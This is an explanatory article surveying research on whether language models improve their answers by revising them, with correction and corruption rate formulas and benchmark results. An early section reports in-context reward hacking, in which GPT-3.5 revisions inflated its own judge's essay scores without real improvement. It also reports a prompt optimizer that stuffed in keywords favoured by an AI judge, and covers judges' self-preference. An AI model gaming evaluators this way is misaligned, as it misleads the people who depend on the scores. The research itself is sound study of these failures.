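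Essays leave even more room for this problem, because a rubric can't define good writing exactly. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) started with 23 human-written college application essays. In each of five rounds, one copy of a model scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it. The researchers hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays with the same rubric. Three of them scored each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay.

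When GPT-3.5 both revised and scored the essays, its scores rose well above the human ones, and the human scores fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. In a sample run, the second rewrite of an essay about leading a school choral team added a closing passage on trust and on inspiring people instead of coercing them, and the model's score for depth rose from 7 to 9. Pan and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking because the loop raises the score without raising the quality that the score is supposed to measure, and without updating any weights.

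A GPT-3.5 judge that saw each essay without the earlier rounds gave scores close to the human scores, so the inflation depended on the conversation as well as the model. The inflation appeared when the writer and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap between the model's scores and the human scores was not statistically significant. GPT-4 also inflated its scores, but by less, and human scores for its later essays rose.

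*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a similar failure in a system that automatically rewrote prompts to raise their scores from an AI judge. The judge heavily weighted certain keywords, so the system learned to wrap every explanation in boilerplate containing them.

### Is it favouritism or poor judgement?

A model might overrate its work because it prefers its own style or because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. Xu and colleagues' formula doesn't distinguish between these causes. They found some evidence that models prefer their own style. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated another system's translations, but overrated them after paraphrasing them. But the paraphrases were also somewhat worse, so the models may just have missed the new errors.

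*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tries to separate these explanations by allowing for the mistakes a judge would make on comparable answers from other models. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this removed almost 99% of the apparent self-preference on average. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a clear preference remained in most of the 11 models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that self-preference persists even when judges use detailed criteria. On medical conversations, a small Gemma model overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points relative to its usual scoring, though Llama models showed no strong preference. The bias was relatively low on criteria that are easier to verify, such as whether an answer followed the instructions. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) finds the bias in reasoning models too.

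In a refinement loop, both causes lead to approval of wrong answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured the consequence across 37 models and nine sets of problems. They defined the gain from a checker as

Gain = precision − solver accuracy

where precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of the answers that pass the check are right, the gain is 15 points. A checker that accepts everything has a gain of zero. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in a different model family. The more alike the two models' answers were, the less the check helped. Stronger solvers were better at checking other families' work, but more likely to accept wrong answers of their own.

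### Changing what the critic sees

Besides using a different model, it can also help to have the judge commit to its own answer before seeing the candidate. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studied judges that assess an answer without a reference solution, and found that they reward plausibility. Committing to an answer first cut the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. Using stronger judges or telling them to recompute the answer did not solve the problem. Chain-of-Verification has a similar rule that the model should answer its questions without seeing the draft.

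The evidence for starting a new conversation is weaker. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often miss errors in their own output that they would correct in text from elsewhere, a blind spot it put at 64.5% on average. This suggests that a review in a fresh session should do better. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the idea on 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts with 150 planted errors. The fresh review had an F1 score of 28.6%, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that are correct. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, but a single review there scored 27.1%, not significantly worse than the fresh review.

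Outside feedback has a much larger effect. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 comments on its mouse translation from a program that had access to the correct version. The comments marked the location, type and severity of each error but did not supply the right words. The score from human raters rose from −11 to −2 and then −1, so GPT-4 could fix the translation once its errors were pointed out.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found the same contrast in newer models. It tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from law, mathematics, the humanities and other fields, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. Over five attempts without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When told which requirements they had missed, most of the large models scored above 90, and Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7 to 98.4. The checklist was also the marking scheme, so this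 feedback revealed much of what a good answer needed.

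## How correction and corruption rates decide whether revision helps

When a model revises a batch of answers without feedback, it usually fixes some wrong ones and spoils some right ones. The correction rate, c, is the share of initially wrong answers that are right after revision. The corruption rate, γ, is the share of initially right answers that are wrong after revision.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted corrections and corruptions by Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. The model initially solved only 230. When it revised its answers, it corrected 381 of the 1,089 wrong ones (c = 35.0%) and corrupted 44 of the 230 right ones (γ = 19.1%). Accuracy rose by (381 − 44)/1,319, or 25.5 percentage points.

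### One round and the break-even point

Let p be the accuracy before revision. Wrong answers make up 1 − p of the total, and correcting a share c of them adds (1 − p)c to accuracy. Right answers make up p, and corrupting a share γ of them subtracts pγ. So

change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − pγ

This is arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on how the model works. It holds exactly for any set of questions on which researchers have marked every answer before and after revision. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calls a set of these paired marks a paired audit.

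Revision breaks even when the two terms are equal, (1 − p)c = pγ, which gives

c = γp/(1 − p)

The multiplier p/(1 − p) is the number of right answers for every wrong one. At 75% accuracy it is 3, so the correction rate c must be at least three times the corruption rate γ to keep accuracy from falling. At 90% it is 9, and at 95% it is 19. Since c can't exceed 100%, revision lowers the accuracy of a model that starts at 95% whenever γ is above 1/19, or about 5.3%, even if the model corrects every mistake.

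Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, estimated the two rates for 11 models. They call 1 − γ the "confidence level" and c the "critique score". The table gives four of their results on GSM8K, in per cent. The last column is the break-even accuracy, calculated as c/(c + γ). A round of revision raises a model's accuracy if it starts below this level and lowers it if it starts above.

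| Model | c | γ | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9 | 8.3 | 71.0 | 78.1 | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 5.6 | 4.1 | 61.2 | 60.9 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.9 | 3.2 | 93.6 | 92.1 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.5 | 0.1 | 95.7 | 95.9 | 98.7 |

GPT-4 Turbo corrupted a smaller share of its right answers than Llama 3 8B did, but it started with far more right answers and had few mistakes to correct. Qwen2.5 72B corrected only one mistake in 13, but its accuracy still rose slightly because it almost never corrupted a right answer.

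### Many rounds

Now suppose that the model revises repeatedly and that both rates stay the same. Let A be the initial accuracy and A_t the accuracy after t rounds. The right answers after a round are those the model kept and those it corrected:

A_t = (1 − γ)A_{t−1} + c(1 − A_{t−1}) = αA_{t−1} + c, where α = 1 − γ − c

Let U be the accuracy that a further round would leave unchanged. Then U = αU + c, so U = c/(c + γ), which is also the break-even accuracy. Subtracting U from both sides of the equation for A_t gives A_t − U = α(A_{t−1} − U). Each round therefore multiplies the distance from U by α, and after t rounds

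A_t = U − α^t(U − A)

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. If α is between 0 and 1, accuracy approaches U without crossing it, whatever the initial accuracy.

If c = 0.20 and γ = 0.05, then U is 0.20/0.25, or 80%, and α is 0.75, so each round closes a quarter of the gap between the model's accuracy and U. A model that starts at 60% rises toward 80%, and one that starts at 90% falls toward it. The last column of the table shows the model that starts at 60% with a perfect stopping signal, which makes γ zero.

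| Round | Start at 60% | Start at 90% | Start at 60%, γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 87.5% | 68.0% |
| 2 | 68.75% | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| 5 | 75.3% | 82.4% | 86.9% |
| Limit | 80% | 80% | 100% |

At the 80% limit, individual answers keep changing but accuracy stays the same. Each round corrects a fifth of the 20% that are wrong and corrupts a twentieth of the 80% that are right, and both equal 4% of all questions.

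### What a stopping signal can do

With γ = 0, the formula becomes A_t = 1 − (1 − c)^t(1 − A), which approaches 100% as t grows for any c above zero. Oracle labels make γ zero because they end revision as soon as an answer is right. Reaching the 100% limit requires the model to have some chance of correcting every question. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tested models that know exactly when an answer is wrong, but not where the error is. It reports that the better of its two correction methods raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 67% to 94% on CSQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, but only from 9% to 25% on AIME competition problems.

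Guessing may explain part of the difference. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) points out that when a model learns that its answer to a four-option question is wrong, it has a 33.3% chance of guessing correctly among the other three. If it remembers which options it has tried, it must reach the right answer within three revisions, even if it doesn't understand the question.

Without an oracle, a program can use an imperfect signal, such as the model's confidence, to decide which answers to revise. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) writes each rate as a product of two shares. The correction rate is the share of wrong answers selected for revision multiplied by the share of those that revision repairs. The corruption rate is the share of right answers selected multiplied by the share of those that revision damages.

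In the earlier example, revising every answer lowered the 90% model's accuracy by 2.5 points. Suppose instead that a signal selects 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones for revision, and that revision corrects and corrupts the selected answers at the same rates as before. The overall correction rate c then falls from 0.20 to 0.16, and the overall corruption rate γ falls from 0.05 to 0.01. The change in accuracy becomes 0.1 × 0.16 − 0.9 × 0.01, a gain of 0.7 points.

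Zhang trained signals of this kind. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the signal selected raised it to 86.0%. But on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning, using the signal left Qwen3-Coder's accuracy at 56.1%, while revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory, partly because the records don't show for every model that the signal was built and tested on separate data.

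Choosing well which answers to revise is of limited use if the model can't repair them. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) examined six sets of self-correction runs and found that 65% to 89% of changed answers were wrong. Very few of the changes replaced a right answer, so most failures swapped one wrong answer for another, which wastes computation but does not lower accuracy.

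Better checking can raise the correction rate c without raising the corruption rate γ. *BiVerify* (2026) compared three methods on the same 543 right and 647 wrong answers to math problems. The two methods that checked answers with programs corrected 9.4% and 12.2% of the wrong answers, while BiVerify, which combines forward and backward checks, corrected 40.3%. All three corrupted about 4% of the right answers. BiVerify therefore gained a net 239 right answers, compared with 41 and 56 for the other two.

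### Is there a safe corruption rate?

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, independently defined the same two rates and used them in a model with two states, correct and incorrect. Their rule is to keep revising only while

c/γ > p/(1 − p)

which is the break-even condition rearranged. They tested seven models on GSM8K, harder mathematics problems and StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning. In these tests, a corruption rate of 0.5% separated the models that revision harmed from those it did not. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level. GPT-5 was among the models that lost accuracy.

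Liu and Meng then changed the prompt so that the model had to verify its answer before revising it. GPT-4o-mini's corruption rate fell from 2% to zero, and revision raised its score by 0.2 points instead of lowering it by 6.2. The new prompt prevented the damage but did little to help the model correct its mistakes, and they suspect that better correction requires training.

The 0.5% threshold is specific to these models and tasks. The break-even condition allows a much higher corruption rate when accuracy is low or the correction rate is high. Llama 3 8B gained seven points on GSM8K with a corruption rate of 8.3%. At 95% accuracy, however, even a corruption rate of 0.5% requires a correction rate of 9.5% to break even, which is more than Qwen2.5 72B achieved.

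### Testing the formula for many rounds

Yang and colleagues (2025) tested their formula with eight models and eight datasets, including GSM8K, programming tasks and multiple-choice questions, but ran only some of the 64 combinations. They estimated c and γ from a single round, predicted the accuracy curve, and compared it with the results of five actual rounds. They prompted each revision by asking the question again. They sampled five responses per question and averaged the results.

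The predicted and measured curves matched closely on the plots. The researchers also started Llama 3 8B at six accuracy levels from 0% to 100%, and all six runs converged on the same value. When they asked the same model "Are you sure?" on GSM8K, its accuracy fell towards a lower limit, as the formula predicts when U is below A.

The model saw only its latest answer in each round, which made constant rates more likely because it had no record of how often it had revised or which answers it had rejected. Self-Refine keeps all earlier drafts and comments in the context, which could change the rates from one round to the next. Yang and colleagues checked directly that the rates stayed nearly constant, but they show this only for Llama 3 8B.

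The formula also normally assumes that a model is more likely to be right after a right answer than after a wrong one, which makes α positive. Yang and colleagues' own earlier measurements (2024) include an exception. With a critical prompt on BoolQ, Llama 3 8B was right 54.6% of the time after a right answer and 62.3% after a wrong one. That makes α about −0.08, so accuracy would overshoot its limit slightly and then alternate above and below it while converging.

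### Questions of different difficulty

Even if each question's correction rate is constant, the average across questions usually isn't, because revision corrects the easy mistakes first and leaves the harder ones for later rounds.

Suppose that half of the mistakes made by the 60% model with the perfect stopping signal each have a 40% chance of correction per round, and the other half have none. The average is 20%, so the first round takes accuracy to 68%, as before. In the second round, the correction rate among the remaining mistakes falls to 15%, so accuracy reaches 72.8% instead of 74.4%. Over further rounds, accuracy approaches 80% rather than 100%, because half of the original mistakes are never corrected.

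*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model corrected about 20% of its errors in the first round and hardly any after that. If it had kept correcting 20% of its remaining errors each round, without corrupting any correct answers, it would have corrected 49% in three rounds. GPT-3.5 and a Claude model kept improving and had corrected 68% and 61% of their errors by the third round. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, and most of the rest came from setting the problem up wrongly or faulty logic. If this is generally true, better models have a higher break-even multiplier and also make mistakes that are harder to correct.

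In programming, *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* finds that whether a model recovers from a failed program depends overwhelmingly on the task. In the study, GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised their programs over several rounds of feedback.

### Rates depend on the prompt and the task

The correction rate c and the corruption rate γ depend on the whole revision procedure, including the prompt, so rates measured with one prompt may not apply to another. When Yang and colleagues (2024) repeated the GSM8K question to Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. A prompt that encouraged criticism raised c from 44.9% to 47.9%, but it also raised γ from 8.3% to 22.3%. With these rates, the identity gives an accuracy of 69.1%, about two points lower than before revision. A prompt that encouraged confidence lowered both rates and gave an accuracy of 75.9%.

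Zhang compared five revision prompts on BoolQ, using the same first answers from 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral prompt did the least harm. More forceful instructions to switch answers increased corruption more than correction. In a larger comparison, revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ but only 10 on GSM8K.

Extra information can also do harm. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them, and 100 when the context also included material written by another model, Mistral. Reitich tested only working programs in this experiment, so it can't show whether the same material would have helped repair broken ones.

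### Predicting results for a new mix of questions

To test whether measured rates predict future results, Reitich generated arithmetic problems with five levels of nesting. Mistral solved each problem alone, then again after reading Llama 3.2's solution. The same identity applies even though this is cross-model help rather than self-correction. Reitich estimated the rates from two batches of problems and used them to predict accuracy on a third.

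When the new batch had the same mix of levels, pooled rates gave an average error of 0.8 points. When Reitich reweighted the batch to contain only one level, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points. The error on the original mix was small partly because overestimates at some levels cancelled underestimates at others.

Adding a second step, in which Qwen 2.5 checked and fixed Mistral's answer, caused a similar problem. In one test, chaining the pooled rates for the two steps overestimated final accuracy on the most deeply nested problems by 10.7 points. Using separate rates for each group cut the error to 6.2 points. Such groups are harder to form on ordinary benchmarks. GSM8K problems have no depth labels, and features such as question length were little help in predicting which answers a second call would correct or corrupt.

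### Corrections that only change the format

A benchmark program has to find the final answer in the model's text before marking it. If the model runs out of space or uses the wrong format, the program counts the answer as wrong. A revision that states the same right answer more clearly then counts as a correction. Revision can also make a right answer unreadable to the program, which counts as a corruption.

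Chen and colleagues separated changes from one readable answer to another from changes in whether an answer was readable at all. In 12 sets of runs where a substantial share of answers were unreadable, changes in readability affected accuracy more than changes of answer did. In a smaller check with two very large models, changes in readability accounted for the entire net change in all five tests, including one gain of 27.5 points. In some runs, changing the prompts to prevent cut-off answers turned an apparent loss from revision into an apparent gain.

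Zhang counted missing answers as wrong, so some of Llama 3.1 8B's 381 corrections on GSM8K may be answers that only became readable on revision. The model's initial accuracy of 17.4% is suspiciously low, since the older Llama 3 8B scored 71.0% on the same benchmark in Yang and colleagues' tests.

Researchers can check for this only if they keep the individual answers, and many publish only the totals. Reitich shows the limits of totals with a test by Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 had eight fewer right answers out of 200 after revision. Nine answers were wrong at the start, so the model could have corrected none of them and corrupted eight right answers, corrected all nine and corrupted 17, or done anything in between.

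## What experiments on prompted self-correction have found

By 2023, several papers had reported that language models could improve their reasoning by reviewing it. Huang and colleagues reran some of those experiments and found that the gains depended on help that an ordinary user would not have. Later experiments have found real gains as well as losses. The largest gains were on problems whose answers are easy to check.

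### Self-correction with and without the right answers

Huang and colleagues tested models on GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (five-option questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). The model answered each question, reviewed its answer, then answered again with the review in its context. It could repeat the last two steps once, so a question took up to five calls. GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 GSM8K problems and 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions. To reduce the cost, the researchers gave the other models 200 random questions from each of these two sets.

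"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" first used oracle labels, as the earlier papers had, to stop the model from revising right answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Guessing could explain most of the CommonSenseQA gain. Once the labels rule out a wrong choice, four options remain, so two different random guesses would correct half of the mistakes on average and raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%.

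The researchers then removed the labels, so the model had to keep or change its answer without them. Accuracy fell for every model on both of the larger tests.

| Model | Test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
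| GPT-4 Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Some of these losses are small. GPT-3.5 got about ten fewer of the 1,319 GSM8K problems right after the first round, and GPT-4 Turbo ended with three fewer correct answers out of 200. But GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA halved, which chance can't explain. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options in that test are often related to the question, so a model that has just been told to look for problems can easily switch to one of them. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three-quarters of the time, but its changes spoiled right answers more often than they fixed wrong ones.

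They also tried three different wordings, none of which raised accuracy for GPT-4 Turbo or Llama 2. GPT-4 Turbo's score on GSM8K fell by only half a point when it was asked to verify its answer and explain why. The same request cut Llama 2's score on CommonSenseQA from 64% to 24% after one round, the worst result of any wording.

Another experiment tested a gain that Self-Refine had reported in writing text that includes a long list of required concepts. With the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, using seven calls to the model in total. But the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 with a single call, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

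Another experiment tested debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and respond to each other's solutions. On GSM8K, two rounds of debate scored 83.0%, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But debate used nine responses per problem. A simple vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%, and a vote over three scored 82.5%.

### The 2024 verdict and the replies to it

Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the research up to May 2024 and concluded that no major study had shown a model correcting itself on general tasks, under fair conditions, using feedback it was prompted to generate. Of two well-known methods with positive results, one used the correct answers to decide when to stop, and the other told the model whether its answer matched the correct one. In Self-Refine, some prompts for the initial answer included worked examples with wrong labels, while the revision prompts had suitable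 instructions.

The survey identifies feedback as the main difficulty, since models can usually improve an answer once they have reliable comments on it. The exceptions include Chain-of-Verification, which works on lists because a model can check each name separately, and the Game of 24, where checking an answer only requires working out whether an expression equals 24. Training can also help, though many of the successful methods used more than 100,000 examples of feedback. The survey's conclusion is based on the evidence available in 2024 and doesn't rule out prompted self-correction. Kamoi and colleagues note that most studies had used simple feedback prompts, which left room for improvement.

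Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, attributed the earlier losses to biased prompts and temperatures above zero. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 correctly answers that a snake in tall grass would be in a field. When told to find problems with this answer, it responds that snakes also live elsewhere and switches to "tropical forest". When asked to verify whether the answer is the most appropriate, it keeps "field".

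One study compared three sets of prompts on four models and six benchmarks, all at temperature 0. With the "find problems" prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's average accuracy fell from 89.1% to 80.5%. With prompts that asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect, it fell to 86.7%. With prompts that avoided even those words, it rose to 89.7%. All four models gained on average with this last set, but only by 0.6 to 1.1 points. On CommonSenseQA, where the original loss had been large, GPT-3.5 gained the equivalent of one question out of 1,221. The neutral wording clearly prevented a lot of damage, but these results are much weaker evidence that the models could find their own mistakes.

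Raising the temperature made GPT-3.5's revisions worse but hardly affected GPT-4 Turbo's. Liu and colleagues think this is because GPT-3.5 tended to give its verdict before its reasons, so a single sampled token could reverse the decision, whereas GPT-4 Turbo gave its reasons first. But a low temperature isn't enough to make self-correction work, because Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 at zero and both lost accuracy after revising their answers.

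Another of their comparisons suggests that some gains from self-correction come from getting the model to reason before it answers. GPT-3.5 scored 75.4% on CommonSenseQA when it answered without explaining its reasoning. A review in which it reasoned before deciding raised this to 75.9%. It got the same score, with less computation, when it reasoned in its first answer and did no review.

The neutral prompts have not proved a general remedy. In the comparison of five prompts on BoolQ described in the previous section, even the neutral one lowered average accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested another proposed remedy, a published prompt that tells the model to keep its answer if confident and update it otherwise. OpenAI had retired the version of GPT-3.5 used in the original study, so they ran the same prompts on two Qwen3.5 models with 400 GSM8K problems and did not reproduce the reported gain.

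### Five models on seven tests

In June 2026, Stav and colleagues published a study of which tasks benefit from self-correction. They tested five models at temperature 0 on the following:

- 234 satisfiability problems, with 19 variables and 40 clauses in their example.
- About 900 questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of 23 kinds of reasoning task. Some 500 needed a short answer and 400 were multiple-choice.
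- 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert-level academic subjects.
- Three word games: Wordle, Hangman and a version of Codenames. In Codenames, the model gives a one-word clue for three of six words, and a second copy of the model guesses which three it means.

The last column of the table combines results from two models because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview partway through the experiments. The scores for Humanity's Last Exam, Wordle and Hangman are from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores are percentages except in Wordle, where the maximum is 1, and Codenames, where it is 3. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain.

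| Test | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 34.6 → 65.0* | 75.6 → 93.6* | 78.6 → 92.7* | 60.7 → 82.9* | 97.0 → 100* |
| BBEH, short answer | 17.0 → 25.7* | 28.8 → 31.9* | 35.3 → 47.0* | 38.2 → 43.4* | 80.9 → 82.3* |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8* | 42.0 → 47.8* | 84.0 → 85.1 |
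| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0* | 16.5 → 23.5* | 34.2 → 35.4 |
| Wordle | 0.02 → 0.00 | 0.31 → 0.37* | 0.04 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.28* | 0.42 → 0.44 |
| Hangman | 34.2 → 35.8 | 42.9 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 51.7* | 46.7 → 48.8 | 55.8 → 58.3 |
| Codenames | 1.18 → 1.22 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 1.03 | 1.20 → 1.29* | 1.89 → 2.07* |

The satisfiability results are the strongest evidence in favour of prompted self-correction. Mistral Large corrected 76 of its answers and corrupted only five. For each of the five models, corrupted answers made up at most 2.1% of the total. However, only the revision prompt included an instruction to go through the clauses one by one, so part of the gain may come from better instructions.

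On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of the questions (17) and corrupted 9.3% (15), so the changes nearly cancelled out. The other four models corrupted between 52% and 77% of the answers they had originally got right. Their accuracy still rose because they had so few right answers to lose. A random choice among five options is right 20% of the time, so a model that starts at 10% could improve just by picking new answers at random.

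The BBEH comparison is hard to interpret because the first prompt asked for an exact short answer or a single letter, while the revision prompt allowed the model to think step by step. By Kamoi and colleagues' test, the first answers may not have been the best the model could give. The comparison on Humanity's Last Exam was fairer in this respect, since the model had to reason step by step from the start.

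In the word games, the model got feedback from the game as well as from its own review. After each guess in Wordle, for example, the game shows which letters are right. Both conditions had this information, so the comparison is fair, but a better final score doesn't show that the model could have improved without it. For Wordle and Hangman, the revision prompt also presented the proposed guess as another player's suggestion. That may matter if models are quicker to spot errors in text they don't treat as their own.

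Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse at Codenames after revising its clues. Stav and colleagues attribute this to over-revision, because the model replaced almost 99% of them. Over-revision can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues and improved. A high revision rate harms performance most when the first clues were good and the replacements are no better.

### Which kinds of reasoning task gained

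Stav and colleagues also had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate each of the 23 BBEH tasks from 1 to 100 for how easy it is to verify an answer and how much reasoning it takes to produce one. They then compared these ratings with the average gain from self-correction.

The rank correlation between gain and ease of verification was 0.65, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation between gain and the amount of reasoning needed was 0.54. Scores rose by 10.1 points on counting objects and 7.9 points on sorting words, both rated relatively easy to verify. Scores fell by 4.3 points on recommending a film, which needs little reasoning and is hard to verify.

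The pattern has exceptions. Logic puzzles about who lives in which house gained the most, 16.2 points, although the judges rated them only 36 for ease of verification. A bracket-matching task had the highest rating, 83, but gained only 3.1 points. The correlation with verifiability was significant for Haiku, DeepSeek and Flash Lite but not for Mistral Large or Gemini 3 Pro. The correlation with reasoning would also appear if the second prompt helped simply by letting the model think step by step.

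### Other methods and answer formats

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 correction methods, some of which use outside tools or extra training, on a benchmark built from about 100 questions from each of seven existing tests. For the methods that needed no extra training, average accuracy rose by 12.7 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and by 5.0 points on competition mathematics. It barely changed on CommonSenseQA and fell by 1.4 points on GSM8K.

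The GPQA result needs some caution because the models averaged 18.6% before revision, below the 25% expected from guessing among the test's usual four options. Unless the benchmark removed the options, some of the first answers were probably in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. This problem is common. Chen and colleagues took existing responses and forced the model to finish each one with a readable answer. In the median case, this removed about 71% of the gap between the apparent effect of revision and the effect of actual changes of answer.

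Results depended heavily on the method. Reflexion, which has a model write down lessons from its failed attempts, raised accuracy on GSM8K by 3.4 points with outside tools and lowered it by 18.8 points without them. Tie and colleagues explain that the method was designed for tools, and that without them weaker models tended to repeat the same wrong answer. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar contrast. In the earlier studies it lists, correction with outside checks or stronger feedback always beat the baseline, while unaided correction had mixed results and often did harm. Some of those outside checks were oracle labels, so the comparison exaggerates what a user could expect.

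Answer format also matters. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six models the same questions with and without answer options and let them revise up to five times. Without options, the models improved in the first round or two, then levelled off or got worse as they replaced right answers with wrong ones. With options, they rarely changed their answers, so they kept the right ones but seldom corrected the wrong ones.

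This stability contrasts with GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA, which is also multiple-choice. The prompts may explain the contrast, because Rahmani and colleagues only asked the models to review their previous responses. Scoring may also have contributed to the difference between formats. A program could match the chosen option exactly, but an AI judge had to mark the free-form answers, and inconsistent marking would itself change the scores.

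### Models that were shown the right answer

*More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) tested whether small models could explain their mistakes when given the correct answer. Eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters answered problems in arithmetic, logic and common sense. After each wrong answer, the model was given its own reasoning and the correct answer, and wrote a hint meant to help it solve the problem without giving the answer away. It then tried the problem again with the hint.

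Average accuracy rose by only 4.4 points, even though the model retried only the problems it had got wrong, so it could not turn any right answers into wrong ones. Some of this gain may come from having a second attempt, because the experiment did not test retries without a hint. Longer hints tended to go with smaller gains, and many were repetitive, drifted off the subject or continued the problem text.

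Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model which can't find its error when it knows the answer is unlikely to find it without the answer. That seems reasonable for these models, but writing a useful hint without revealing the answer is a separate skill, and a model might be able to fix a solution without being able to give good advice about it. The results also provide little evidence about larger models, though their fluent explanations of errors can be unreliable too. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models and found that a model's explanation of its mistake could conflict with its accuracy and confidence in other sessions.

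### Results from late 2026

Zhang's study, published in September 2026, shows that whether self-correction helps depends on the model and the test. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. On the causal reasoning test, one Qwen coding model gained 27.6 points and another lost 41.2.

Zhang tested only models with downloadable weights, which excluded the leading commercial ones, and Stav and colleagues ran their tests in the first half of 2026. Neither study therefore shows how the strongest models released in the second half of the year respond when asked to check their work. The June results suggest that such requests may help less as models improve, since Gemini Pro started highest on every test and usually gained little. But it also had the least room to improve on satisfiability, where it corrected all of its remaining errors.

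### Comparison at equal cost

A round of self-correction takes three calls to the model, the same number as a vote over three separate answers. On GSM8K, such a vote raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 5.8 points in Huang and colleagues' test. With Liu and colleagues' neutral prompts, three calls for self-correction raised the accuracy of a later version of GPT-3.5 by 0.3 points. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the model versions and settings differ.

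Kamoi and colleagues argue that anyone who claims self-correction is the better method should compare it with voting, or with sampling several answers and ranking them, using a similar amount of computation. Many studies don't do this; Stav and colleagues, for example, compare revised answers only with first answers. Tie and colleagues do report token use. On 150 competition mathematics problems, Chain-of-Verification scored 75.0% with an average of 2,019 tokens, while a single step-by-step answer scored 69.5% with 1,804. This result favours correction, but they didn't test voting.

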